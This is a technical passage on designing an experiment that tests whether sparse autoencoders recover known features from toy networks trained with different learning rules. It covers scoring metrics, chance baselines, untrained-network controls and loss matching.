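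Dividing each network's activations by their root-mean-square length puts all arms on the same scale while preserving angles and the relative lengths of the directions. Whitening, which equalises the variance in every direction, would go too far because it would undo the stretching of the hidden space that some learning rules may cause. In the untied version, running the autoencoders on both Wx and W*x already shows the effect of that stretching.

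Activations whose mean is far from zero can also cause latents to die. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures this offset by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When γ is large, latents that point away from the mean never fire, so they receive no gradient and cannot easily recover. On synthetic data with a large offset, subtracting the mean raised the average best cosine similarity between latents and true features from 0.38 to 0.97.

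The offset is much smaller in the running example. With 32 random directions of length 1, the mean has a length of about 0.14 and the standard deviations have a combined length of 0.72, so γ is about 0.2. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for the share of latents that start out dead. For 100,000 samples it is Φ(−4.26/γ), which is practically zero at γ = 1 and only 1.7% at γ = 2. The activations can therefore stay uncentred, which has the small advantage that h is exactly zero when no feature is active. The autoencoder should have a decoder bias that starts at zero. If γ exceeds 1 in any arm, the experimenter should centre the activations in every arm.

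### Penalty, number of active latents and width

Even at equal scale, one value of λ produces different numbers of active latents in different arms, because the networks differ in how many features they represent and how much these overlap. It is better to compare L1 autoencoders at the same average number of active latents, known as L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with synthetic activations and known features, used an automatic controller that raises λ after each batch if L0 is above the target and lowers it if L0 is below. Each adjustment changes λ by at most 0.03%, and adjustments are a hundred times smaller while L0 is already moving towards the target. The decoder directions must also have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions.

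A TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active latents for each input. Its batch version, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, fixes only the average over a batch. That suits the running example, because 19% of inputs have no active feature and 2% have more than four. An L1 autoencoder is also worth training. It did poorly on the standard benchmark but matched the true directions best when the features' values varied widely.

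No single L0 is right for every arm, because a network that represents all 32 features has 1.6 of them active on average, while one that represents 16 has 0.8. Each network should therefore get autoencoders with k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the results should show the whole curve. There is no point in going above 8, because the limit would then hardly restrict the solution. In an 8-dimensional space, any point that a set of latents can reach with non-negative activations can also be reached with at most eight of them.

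The autoencoder's encoder and decoder should have separate weights. When feature directions overlap, the best encoder direction for a feature is tilted away from the features it overlaps with, while the best decoder direction is the feature's own, so tied weights force a compromise. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tied the weights for conceptual clarity, and its estimates of superposition in toy models still correlated at 0.94 with the known values.

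An early result from the AI safety company Conjecture is useful for choosing the autoencoder's width. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) generated activations from known random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained L1 autoencoders on them. Recovery was almost complete when the autoencoder had between one and eight times as many latents as there were features. Penalties from roughly 0.03 to 0.3 worked well, but wider autoencoders needed larger ones, so it isn't safe to tune width and penalty separately. In the running example, 64 latents give two per feature. A few runs with 128 would allow a comparison with Bal's results.

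### L1 and TopK on the same toy model

Bal trained both types of sparse autoencoder on the toy network that represents 22 of its 32 features, using 128 latents and three random seeds for each type. The threshold for recovery was an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90.

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 represented features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
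| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty recovered at most 77% of the represented features, but recovery was still rising at the largest penalty tested, so a larger one might recover more. Reconstruction error would have been a poor way to choose the setting, since the autoencoder with the lowest error recovered the fewest features.

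Bal also measured how much the L1 penalty shrinks activations by keeping the set of active latents for each input fixed and re-optimising only their values. In the L1 autoencoder the values rose by 22.5% on average, which removed 91% of the reconstruction error. In the TopK autoencoder the average value didn't change. Shrinkage makes L1 activations unreliable as estimates of x_i, although it doesn't by itself change which latents fire.

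Recovery at k = 13 rose from 11% to 82% (18 of the 22 features) when Bal later retrained everything with a fully deterministic procedure. He attributes the changed counts to different trained weights, but the change is so large that neither figure is a dependable estimate for that setting. Recovery at k = 4 was 22 of 22 both times.

Perfect recovery at k = 4 also doesn't mean that the latents fire at the right times. An average of 1.1 of the 22 represented features are active at a time, but four latents fired on almost every input. Even if each represented feature had its own latent that fired exactly when the feature was active, those correct firings would make up only 28% of the total.

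### Four scores and a small example

Most recovery scores start from a table of cosines. Let C_ij be the cosine between the direction of feature i and the decoder direction of latent j. The simplest score, which Sharkey and his coauthors used, is the mean maximum cosine:

MMC = (1/n) Σ_i max_j C_ij

Several features can share one latent under this score. The matched correlation used by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prevents this by pairing features and latents one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total as large as possible:

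MCC = (1/min(n, L)) Σ |C_ij| over the matched pairs

Here L is the number of latents. Bal's score is the share of features whose best cosine reaches a threshold, such as 0.90.

The F1 score concerns firing instead of direction. For a feature and its matched latent, precision P is the share of the latent's firings at which the feature is active. Recall R is the share of the feature's active inputs on which the latent fires. Then

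F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Consider three features in two dimensions: A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0) and C = (0, 1). A and B are an opposite pair. An autoencoder has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96), which give these cosines:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.00 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Feature B | −1.00 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Feature C | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

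No latent points along B, but latent 1 matches B perfectly if the score ignores signs. The next table gives the scores with and without signs, both for the original latents and after replacing latent 3 with a second copy of latent 1. The signed score counts negative cosines as zero.

| Score | Original, unsigned | Original, signed | With the copy, unsigned | With the copy, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
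| Mean maximum cosine | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| One-to-one matched cosine | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Share at 0.90 or above | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% |

One-to-one matching solves the problem in the original autoencoder, because A and B can't both be matched to latent 1. It fails if there is a spare copy of latent 1, because the matching assigns the copy to B. Wide autoencoders often have spare latents, so the matching also needs to use signed cosines.

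The F1 score shows the error more clearly. Suppose A and B are each active 5% of the time, independently, and latent 1 fires whenever A's value exceeds B's. For A, the latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.975, since it misses A only when B is also active and larger. Its F1 is 0.99 for A and 0.03 for B.

### How width and averaging inflate the scores

A wide autoencoder gets good cosines by chance, especially in a space with few dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (m − 1)/2. For m = 8, this gives the following values for latents that point in random directions:

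| Latents | Median best cosine, unsigned | Share of features at 0.90 or above, unsigned | The same share, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.74 | 3% | 2% |
| 128 | 0.83 | 11% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 0.91 | 62% | 38% |

Bal's first result for k = 13, also 11%, is therefore no better than 128 random directions would achieve. The mean maximum cosine is especially hard to interpret because chance alone can produce 0.83, which looks like good recovery. With a threshold of 0.90, 64 latents and signed cosines, the chance level is only 3%.

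A high average F1 can hide missed features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assigned each latent to its closest feature and averaged over latents, which suited their benchmark because its autoencoders had far fewer latents than there were features. But this average would be 1 even if all the latents perfectly tracked the same five features, so they also reported uniqueness, the number of different features tracked divided by the number of latents. In the toy experiment, averaging over features is simpler, so that a feature without a latent scores zero.

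Choosing the latent with the best F1 for each feature and scoring it on the same inputs would also slightly favour wide autoencoders. The experimenter should choose the matches on half of the scoring inputs and calculate F1 on the other half. For reference, a latent that fires on every input has an F1 of 0.095 for a feature that is active on 5% of inputs. If two latents each cover half of a feature's active inputs and never fire otherwise, each scores 0.67.

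### Matches that never fire

Bal tested the matched latents by intervening on them. He measured all effects at the toy network's output, after passing the autoencoder's reconstruction through the network's own decoder. For each feature and its matched latent there were three tests:

1. **Firing.** Activate only that feature, in 500 samples, and record how often the latent fires.
2. **Ablation.** On inputs with only that feature active, set the latent to zero. Divide the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
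3. **Steering.** On inputs without the feature, force the latent to a fixed value, with the sign of the match. Divide the rise in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.

In the deterministic run with k = 4, the median ratio was 134 for ablation and 38 for steering, so most matched latents affected the intended output far more than other outputs. But the latents matched to two of the 22 recovered features never fired when those features were active, even though their absolute cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

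Both features belonged to pairs with nearly opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and the same latent was the best unsigned match for both. It fired on every sample of feature 1, with an ablation ratio of 535. It never fired on samples of feature 8, because the activity lay in the opposite direction and the ReLU set it to zero, so ablating the latent there had no effect. Steering it with a negative value still raised the output of feature 8, with a ratio of 310. Features 0 and 5 shared another latent in the same way.

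Ablation tests whether the autoencoder uses a latent to represent a feature, while steering tests whether moving along the latent's direction affects the feature's output. For an opposite pair, ablation fails but steering succeeds, using a negative activation that this autoencoder can never produce on its own. The firing and ablation results are therefore the relevant ones for recovery.

A latent can also fail to fire because other latents keep displacing it from the k largest. Bal found one such case at k = 13, with a cosine of 0.924. It was so close to the cutoff that the count of silent matches changed from three to four between Linux and Windows builds of the same software. The latent points in the right direction, so the sign of its cosine distinguishes this failure from an opposite pair.

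Bal's summary overstates his result when it says that up to 77% of features that pass the recovery threshold have silent matches. In the first run at k = 13, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired, but only one of these 17 had a cosine above 0.90. In the deterministic run, 3 of the 18 recovered features had silent matches, and all three belonged to opposite pairs.

It is also unclear whether feature 8 lacked a latent. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the largest unsigned cosine, so a latent at −0.9997 would be chosen over one at +0.98 that fired correctly. This procedure can't establish his conclusion that the autoencoder learned one latent per shared axis, but searching for the largest signed cosine would.

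### Opposite pairs could favour one learning rule

Opposite pairs of features make unsigned scores too high, and different learning rules probably produce different numbers of these pairs, so the error probably differs between arms. Bal's network, which he trained by gradient descent, had at least three pairs with cosines close to −1 among its 22 represented features. Oja's rule is expected to produce a random projection as its encoder, and 32 random directions in 8 dimensions contain an average of only 0.02 pairs with a cosine below −0.95. Unsigned scoring could therefore make backpropagation look better than Oja's rule even if the autoencoder worked equally well on both. In the extreme case, if a network arranged its 32 features as 16 opposite pairs, 16 latents would give a perfect unsigned score while firing for only half of the features. Each network's results should include the number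 of pairs with a cosine below −0.95.

An autoencoder with signed latents, which can be positive or negative, would not help because it would merge unrelated features that the toy model represents in opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder of this kind. Using one latent for two opposite directions saves space when both belong to a single scale, such as pressure that is too high or too low. Even in language models, though, Wieciech and colleagues found that the two sides of a latent rarely had meanings that a reader could name as opposites.

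Ordinary autoencoders sometimes learn two opposite latents for a single variable. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an optimal autoencoder does this only when the variable is dense, and uses one latent when the variable is zero more than half the time. Features in the running example are zero 95% of the time, so two opposite latents should normally correspond to two features.

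### Which scores track the true features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types of autoencoder on a much harder problem than the toy model. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features. The best type reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the same activations with the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.97. The activations therefore contained information that the autoencoders didn't fully extract.

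The same comparison would be useful in the toy experiment. Training one logistic classifier per feature on h shows how well a simple detector can do with a given W. When a latent's F1 is low and the classifier's is too, the network's geometry is limiting detection. If the classifier's F1 is high, the autoencoder has missed information that was available in h.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the synthetic benchmark to check the indirect scores that researchers use on language models, where the true features are unknown. He trained 35 autoencoders and compared the rankings from each indirect score with those from MCC and F1. These are some of the rank correlations for features that the autoencoders were large enough to learn:

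| Indirect score | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting one feature from 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Detecting combinations of features from 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The last two methods in the table remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. With 10 latents removed, spurious correlation removal ranked an artificial autoencoder with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The toy experiment doesn't need any of these substitutes because its features are known.

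MCC and F1 can also diverge. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell in four of the five types, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. Extra firings reduce precision but don't necessarily change the decoder directions. An experimenter who tuned each arm's autoencoders for MCC could therefore choose a larger k than one who tuned them for F1.

In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a working language-model autoencoder, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. A standard detection score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, because it uses only the encoder. The direct scores could also rate a broken autoencoder highly if one latent had a feature's direction and another fired for it. In the toy experiment, shuffling would leave the set of decoder directions and the firing patterns unchanged, so the mean maximum cosine would stay the same, as would F1 if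 the experimenter matched latents to features by firing.

### A primary score and its denominator

The primary score should require the same latent to have the right direction and the right firing. For each possible pair of feature i and latent j, let

s_ij = F1_ij if C_ij ≥ 0.90, and 0 otherwise

with signed cosines. Match features and latents one to one so that the total of s_ij is as large as possible, and divide the total by the number of features. This gives no credit to opposite matches or shuffled decoders, and a spare latent can't make up for a missing one. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 will show whether the results depend on the exact cutoff. The signed mean maximum cosine and average F1 are useful secondary scores, because they help explain a low result.

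A feature whose direction has a squared length below 0.1 should score zero, because even a very short direction can match a latent by chance. In Bal's deterministic run, the network represented only 22 of the 32 features, but the autoencoder with k = 4 had matches above 0.90 for 24, including two that the network had dropped.

The remaining choice is whether to divide by all 32 features or only by those the network represents. Here is an invented example:

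| | Represented features | Average score per represented feature | Average score over all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 30 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Arm B | 16 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Arm B ranks first if we score only the features a network represents, and arm A ranks first if we score all the features in the data. The autoencoder worked better on each feature that arm B's networks represented, but someone studying those networks would find far fewer of the data's features.

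The primary score should be the average over all features. If it covered only represented features, a learning rule could score higher because its networks dropped the features that are hardest to recover, and the ranking could depend on the length threshold. Because unrepresented features score zero, the primary score equals the share of features represented times the average score per represented feature. Arm A's 0.66 is 30/32 × 0.70, and arm B's 0.45 is 16/32 × 0.90. The results should always include both factors, so that readers can tell whether arms differ in what the networks learned to represent or in how well the autoencoder recovers it.

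## What an untrained network scores

An encoder with random weights already gives every feature its own direction. Its hidden activity Wx is a random projection of a sparse input, and a sparse autoencoder can often recover the feature directions from such a projection even though the network has learned nothing. If every arm of the experiment gets a high recovery score, the reason may be only that the data are sparse, and we can't tell without an untrained network's score for comparison.

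With random columns of length 1, tied weights and zero biases, the untrained network in the running example has an expected loss of about 1.1 on its own task, twice the loss from outputting zero for every feature. But the autoencoder never receives the network's output, so this high loss doesn't lower the recovery score.

### Conditions for recovery

Suppose first that the directions are known and the problem is to find which features are active in one sample. A classical result guarantees a unique sparsest answer if the number of active features k satisfies

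k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

where μ is the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two directions. The Welch bound limits how small μ can be:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

In the running example, an ideal arrangement has the coherence of 0.31 given earlier, so even then the guarantee holds only up to k = 2, which covers 79% of inputs. A random W usually has a coherence above 0.8, so the guarantee holds only up to k = 1, which covers 52%.

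This guarantee is for the worst case, and typical samples are easier. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, shows that random directions usually suffice if

m ≥ C k ln(n/k)

The constant C depends on the method and is around 2 for L1 methods on large problems. In the running example, k ln(n/k) is 3.5 for one active feature, 5.5 for two, 7.1 for three and 8.3 for four. Eight hidden units would be enough for up to three active features if C were 1, but for only one if C were 2. The formula is only a rough guide for such a small network, but it suggests that recovering the features with a random W is neither trivial nor hopeless.

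The autoencoder also has to learn the directions, which makes its task harder, but it has the advantage of being able to combine evidence from every sample in which a feature is active.

Average overlap is as uninformative here as it was for Oja's rule. Random columns have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.35, close to the minimum of 0.31. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the two values are 0.100 and 0.098. A low average doesn't guarantee recovery either. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the example of several copies of the same orthogonal directions. In the running example, four copies of the eight axes would reach the minimum exactly, but every feature would share its direction with three others and no method could tell them apart.

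A random W has on average 2.4 pairs of features with a cosine above 0.8 (less than 37 degrees apart), and an autoencoder might merge the two features in such a pair. Eight dimensions can fit 240 directions at least 60 degrees apart, so a learning rule could easily avoid these pairs. If training makes directions easier to recover, it most likely does so by avoiding them.

### What theory guarantees

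The strongest positive results assume extreme sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses an autoencoder with tied weights, no biases and no penalty. As the probability that a feature is active goes to zero, the optimal autoencoder recovers every feature exactly, and this solution is unique if the autoencoder has one latent per feature. The theorem assumes that no two feature directions have a positive cosine.

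The running example can't meet that requirement. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m nonzero vectors with no positive cosine between any two of them, so the theorem covers at most 16 represented features here, whether the network is trained or random. The data aren't sparse enough either, because 60% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two.

The same paper shows that, with less sparse data, an autoencoder can have the right directions and still give the wrong activations. Suppose one feature has its own dimension, two others point in opposite directions, and the three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The optimal latents have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the largest feature becomes smaller than the first and the third disappears. A score based only on cosines would still be perfect.

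In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that, under stated conditions on the data, their training method recovers all the features from activations modeled as X = HV. The rows of V are the feature directions, and each row of H has only a few nonzero entries, all positive. The method adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires neither too often nor too rarely. The theorem concerns large problems, so it doesn't guarantee success with 32 features in 8 dimensions. But the model doesn't require V to have been learned by a network, so in principle a random encoder can qualify as well as a trained one.

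### Random directions in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested feature recovery on synthetic activations that didn't come from a network. Each sample combined an average of 20 features, with log-normal values, from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In one version, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, and most features were rare. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the number of features in the data and the average number active per sample.

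The four types were TopK; its batch version; JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own. The last two columns of the table give the mean best cosine on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with correlated features described earlier.

| Autoencoder | Features recovered, equal probabilities | Features recovered, unequal probabilities | Benchmark, k = 20 | Benchmark, k = 100 |
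|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Batch TopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance when the probabilities were equal. When the probabilities were unequal, all four types explained about 71% but recovered almost no features except the most frequent ones.

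The TopK result is the clearest evidence that features can be recovered without training the network. The problem had 32 features per dimension, compared with four in the running example, and k ln(n/k) was 101, about equal to the number of dimensions. These matches can't be due to chance, since random directions in 100 dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.8.

The failures include the batch version, which had seemed the better choice for the running example. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. Every network in the experiment should therefore be tested with both TopK and the batch version. If only the batch version ran and every arm scored near zero, the cause could be the autoencoder rather than the networks.

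### Frozen dictionaries on language models

In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores on language models require learned latents. They trained autoencoders on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. One version had a frozen decoder and another had a frozen encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

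These results are for batch TopK autoencoders with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
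| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each of 200 latents and used it to predict when the latent would fire. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

Across both models, the fully trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, and it was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the frozen versions "match" the trained ones is therefore too strong. The frozen decoder in the table also had some information about the data, because its random directions followed the covariance of the model's activations. Even so, the gaps are small enough that a good score on one of these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found real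 features. TopK, which did well on the synthetic data, had no special advantage here.

Only the fully frozen decoder is a useful control for the toy experiment. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of starting close enough to a given feature to align with it. But in the toy experiment's 8 dimensions, a latent that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.90 with any feature that starts less than 63 degrees away. With 64 latents, nearly every feature would have at least one that starts that close.

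### Randomly initialised transformers

Other researchers have randomised the network instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models at initialisation and with two versions that had new random weights at the same scale as the trained weights. One of these two versions kept the trained token embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding.

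Automatic descriptions of the latents predicted their firing about equally well for trained and random models, especially large ones, but were close to chance for the noise control. We would expect this if the sparse structure came from the text. If activations have the form Dz, where z is sparse, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives WDz, which is still a combination of a few directions. This argument is exact in the toy model, because the input is sparse by construction and the encoder is a single matrix.

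The latents did differ in how abstract they were. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The description score didn't reflect this effect of training. In earlier studies, according to the same paper, description scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts needn't be sparse in the input, so a random network may have no sparse structure to pass on.

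Borobia and colleagues found a geometric measure that separates trained from random models. For feature directions W_i, define the leverage

h_i = W_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W_i

The leverages add up to m, and each measures how much of the space a feature has to itself. The lowest average interference that any linear readout of these directions can achieve, divided by the lowest possible for that n and m, is

R = m/(n(n − m)) × (Σ 1/h_i − n)

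R equals 1 if all features have the same leverage and is larger otherwise. Random directions in matrices of the same shapes as real dictionaries had values between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The 40 published matrices that Borobia and colleagues examined, including 24 autoencoder decoders, had values between 1.0055 and 1.2018. Autoencoders trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of one small model, SmolLM2-135M, had values between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than those for the trained model in all ten layers. Training an autoencoder therefore doesn't produce the uneven leverage by itself, although this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

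By this measure, the trained models' dictionaries were less evenly arranged than random ones. Small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained with squared error on a synthetic task were far worse, with R between 18.6 and 32.3. With a fourth-power loss, R was 1.0002. So training can produce a W that is harder to read linearly than a random one, particularly with the squared error that the toy model uses. R takes little compute to calculate for every W in the experiment, but it should be compared with R for random matrices of the same size, because with 32 columns in 8 dimensions, chance alone puts R roughly 5% above 1.

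### Learning rules compared with brain data

Leutenegger's comparison of learning rules shows that an untrained control can change a result and can itself mislead. He measured how well differences between a network's responses to 720 images correlated with differences between the brain's responses to the same images. He compared the networks' first convolutional layer with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. One of the rules, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), changes a connection according to which of two units fires first.

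| Network | Layers that the rule trained | Test accuracy | V1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 10% | 0.053 |
| STDP | Convolutional layers only | 57% | 0.027 |
| Backpropagation | All | 75% | 0.022 |
| Predictive coding | Convolutional layers only | 57% | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | All, with random feedback in the convolutional layers | 39% | 0.009 |

Every learning rule appears to have made the match worse than it was in the untrained network, which is the table's first row. Without that row, the table would look like a ranking of learning rules. But Leutenegger also notes that each image's brightness alone, a single number, scored 0.054, so a network could do well without interesting features.

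A follow-up, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), first reported that predictive coding and STDP preserved more of the match than backpropagation did. Leutenegger withdrew this after finding that the normalisation layers in those two conditions had stayed in training mode during scoring. With the error fixed, predictive coding lowered the V1 score by 0.040 and backpropagation by 0.031. He also found that his predictive coding had changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% in 40 epochs and had never updated the third layer. The predictive coding network is therefore close to a second untrained control, and its score is little evidence about the rule.

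Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, has since explained that the untrained network's lead didn't hold up because it came from a pattern of brain activity common to all the images. Removing this pattern reduced the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset with eight people, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network under the standard normalisation. When he instead fitted a regression from network activity to brain activity, backpropagation beat the untrained network in both datasets and the three other rules in the first. A simple model based on brightness and contrast did better than all the networks.

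The toy experiment can avoid some of these problems. Each run should record how far W has moved from its starting value, because an arm whose weights have barely moved is still an untrained network. Every arm and its control should also start from the same weights. Leutenegger's feedback alignment and STDP networks lacked a matched control because their starting weights were about 2.4 times as large as those of the untrained network.

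### The controls and what they would mean

The experiment needs five controls, all scored in the same way as the trained networks.

| Control | How to make it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Network at initialisation | Use the W from the start of each run | Recovery from sparse data without learning |
| Matched lengths | Keep the length of each trained column, but give it a random direction | Recovery from the number and length of the directions alone |
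| Perfect dictionary | Fix the decoder at the true directions and train only the autoencoder's encoder | Firing accuracy when the directions are right |
| Randomised dictionary | Fix the decoder at random directions and train only the encoder | The score from chance matches |
| Gaussian activations | Replace h with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance | Direction matches without sparse structure |

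If an arm scores about the same as its networks did at initialisation, training has made no net difference to recovery. If this happens in every arm and the scores are high, the autoencoder works regardless of the learning rule, but only because it would work with almost any encoder, trained or not.

If an arm scores differently from its initial networks, the matched-length control, which keeps the lengths of the trained feature vectors but randomizes their directions, helps explain why. Suppose a learning rule drops half the features and the autoencoder recovers the rest unusually well. If the control does equally well, the improvement comes from having fewer features in the space. If the trained W does better than the control, its directions are better arranged.

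A trained W could score below the matched-length control even without a bug, because the toy network's decoder may work despite overlaps that cause errors in an autoencoder. If backpropagation scored below random directions and another rule scored level with them, the other rule's higher score might only mean that it had learned less.

Comparing the perfect dictionary's training loss, including any penalty, with the ordinary autoencoder's helps show why the autoencoder fails. If the perfect dictionary has the lower loss, the autoencoder's training missed a better solution, and more training or new starting points may help. If it has the higher loss, the autoencoder's objective favours the wrong directions at that setting. If it has the lower loss but its latents still fire at the wrong times, having the right directions isn't enough for this type of encoder.

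The randomised dictionary and the Gaussian activations should both score close to the 3% chance level calculated earlier for 64 latents. A much higher score would suggest an error in the matching or the code.

The initial networks are worth scoring before they are trained, since this requires only autoencoder runs. Activation probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give k ln(n/k) values of about 2.5, 4.8 and 7.4, which range from easy to nearly as hard as 8 hidden units allow. If the random networks already score close to 1 at 0.05, no learning rule can measurably improve on them there, and the main comparison should use a higher probability. If they score close to zero, a lower probability would be better, because the experiment couldn't detect a learning rule that makes recovery worse.

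## Networks that reach different losses

Networks trained with different learning rules will probably end at different losses. On the running example, backpropagation should finish near 0.12, feedback alignment somewhat higher, and Oja's rule only a little below 0.385. If the autoencoder recovers fewer features from the networks with higher loss, the learning rule may have arranged the features in a way that is hard to separate. But it may also have trained the network badly, so that some features are missing and no autoencoder could recover them.

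### How an unfinished network imitates superposition

Bal ran into a related problem in a network with 20 features and 20 hidden units, which has room for every feature. Training should therefore give each feature its own dimension, however sparse the data are. But after 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features counted as superposed at 95% sparsity and about 82% at 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero. At 99% sparsity, a feature is active in one input out of a hundred, so the network rarely gets a gradient for it and needs more steps than it would on dense data.

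The false superposition comes from the random starting weights. In a random 20-by-20 matrix with columns of equal length, the squared cosine between two columns averages 1/20, so a feature's dimensionality is about 1/(1 + 19/20) = 0.51. Bal classed features with dimensionality between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposed, which would include nearly every feature of an untrained network. In the running example, dimensionality is about 0.21 for random directions and 0.25 for an even arrangement, so it barely distinguishes an untrained network from a trained one.

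A square version of the running example, with 8 features and 8 hidden units, is a test for unfinished training that takes little compute. A perfect solution exists, and every main arm should come close to it. Even centred Oja learning should do so, because it makes the rows of W orthogonal with length 1, and in a square matrix the columns are then orthogonal too. If an arm has a substantial loss, it needs more steps or different settings. With untied weights, dimensionality should be calculated from the standard factorisation W*.

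The number of steps also has to change with the sparsity. Under plain gradient descent, the average update for a feature is proportional to how often the feature is active. If you lower the activation probability from 0.05 to 0.02 because of the runs on untrained networks, training needs about 2.5 times as many steps.

### Ways to make the arms comparable

| Method | What the arms share | Main problem |
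|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Number of weight updates | Slow rules may be unfinished |
| Equal compute | Amount of arithmetic | Expensive rules get very few updates |
| Equal tuning effort | Number of settings tried | Final losses can still differ |
| Matched-loss checkpoints | Test loss | Some networks are finished and others are not |
| Recovery plotted against loss | Nothing; the whole run is visible | The curves may not overlap |

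Comparing the rules after equal numbers of steps is not neutral, because a step means something different for each rule. With 256 pairs, a step of the evolution strategy takes 171 times as much compute as a step of backpropagation. Equal compute would leave the evolution strategy with too few steps, about 175 instead of 30,000. Each step moves the weights about 0.01 along the gradient, so 175 steps would move them at most 1.75, while the vector of all the starting weights has a length of 8. The result would show that evolution strategies need a lot of compute, which is already known.

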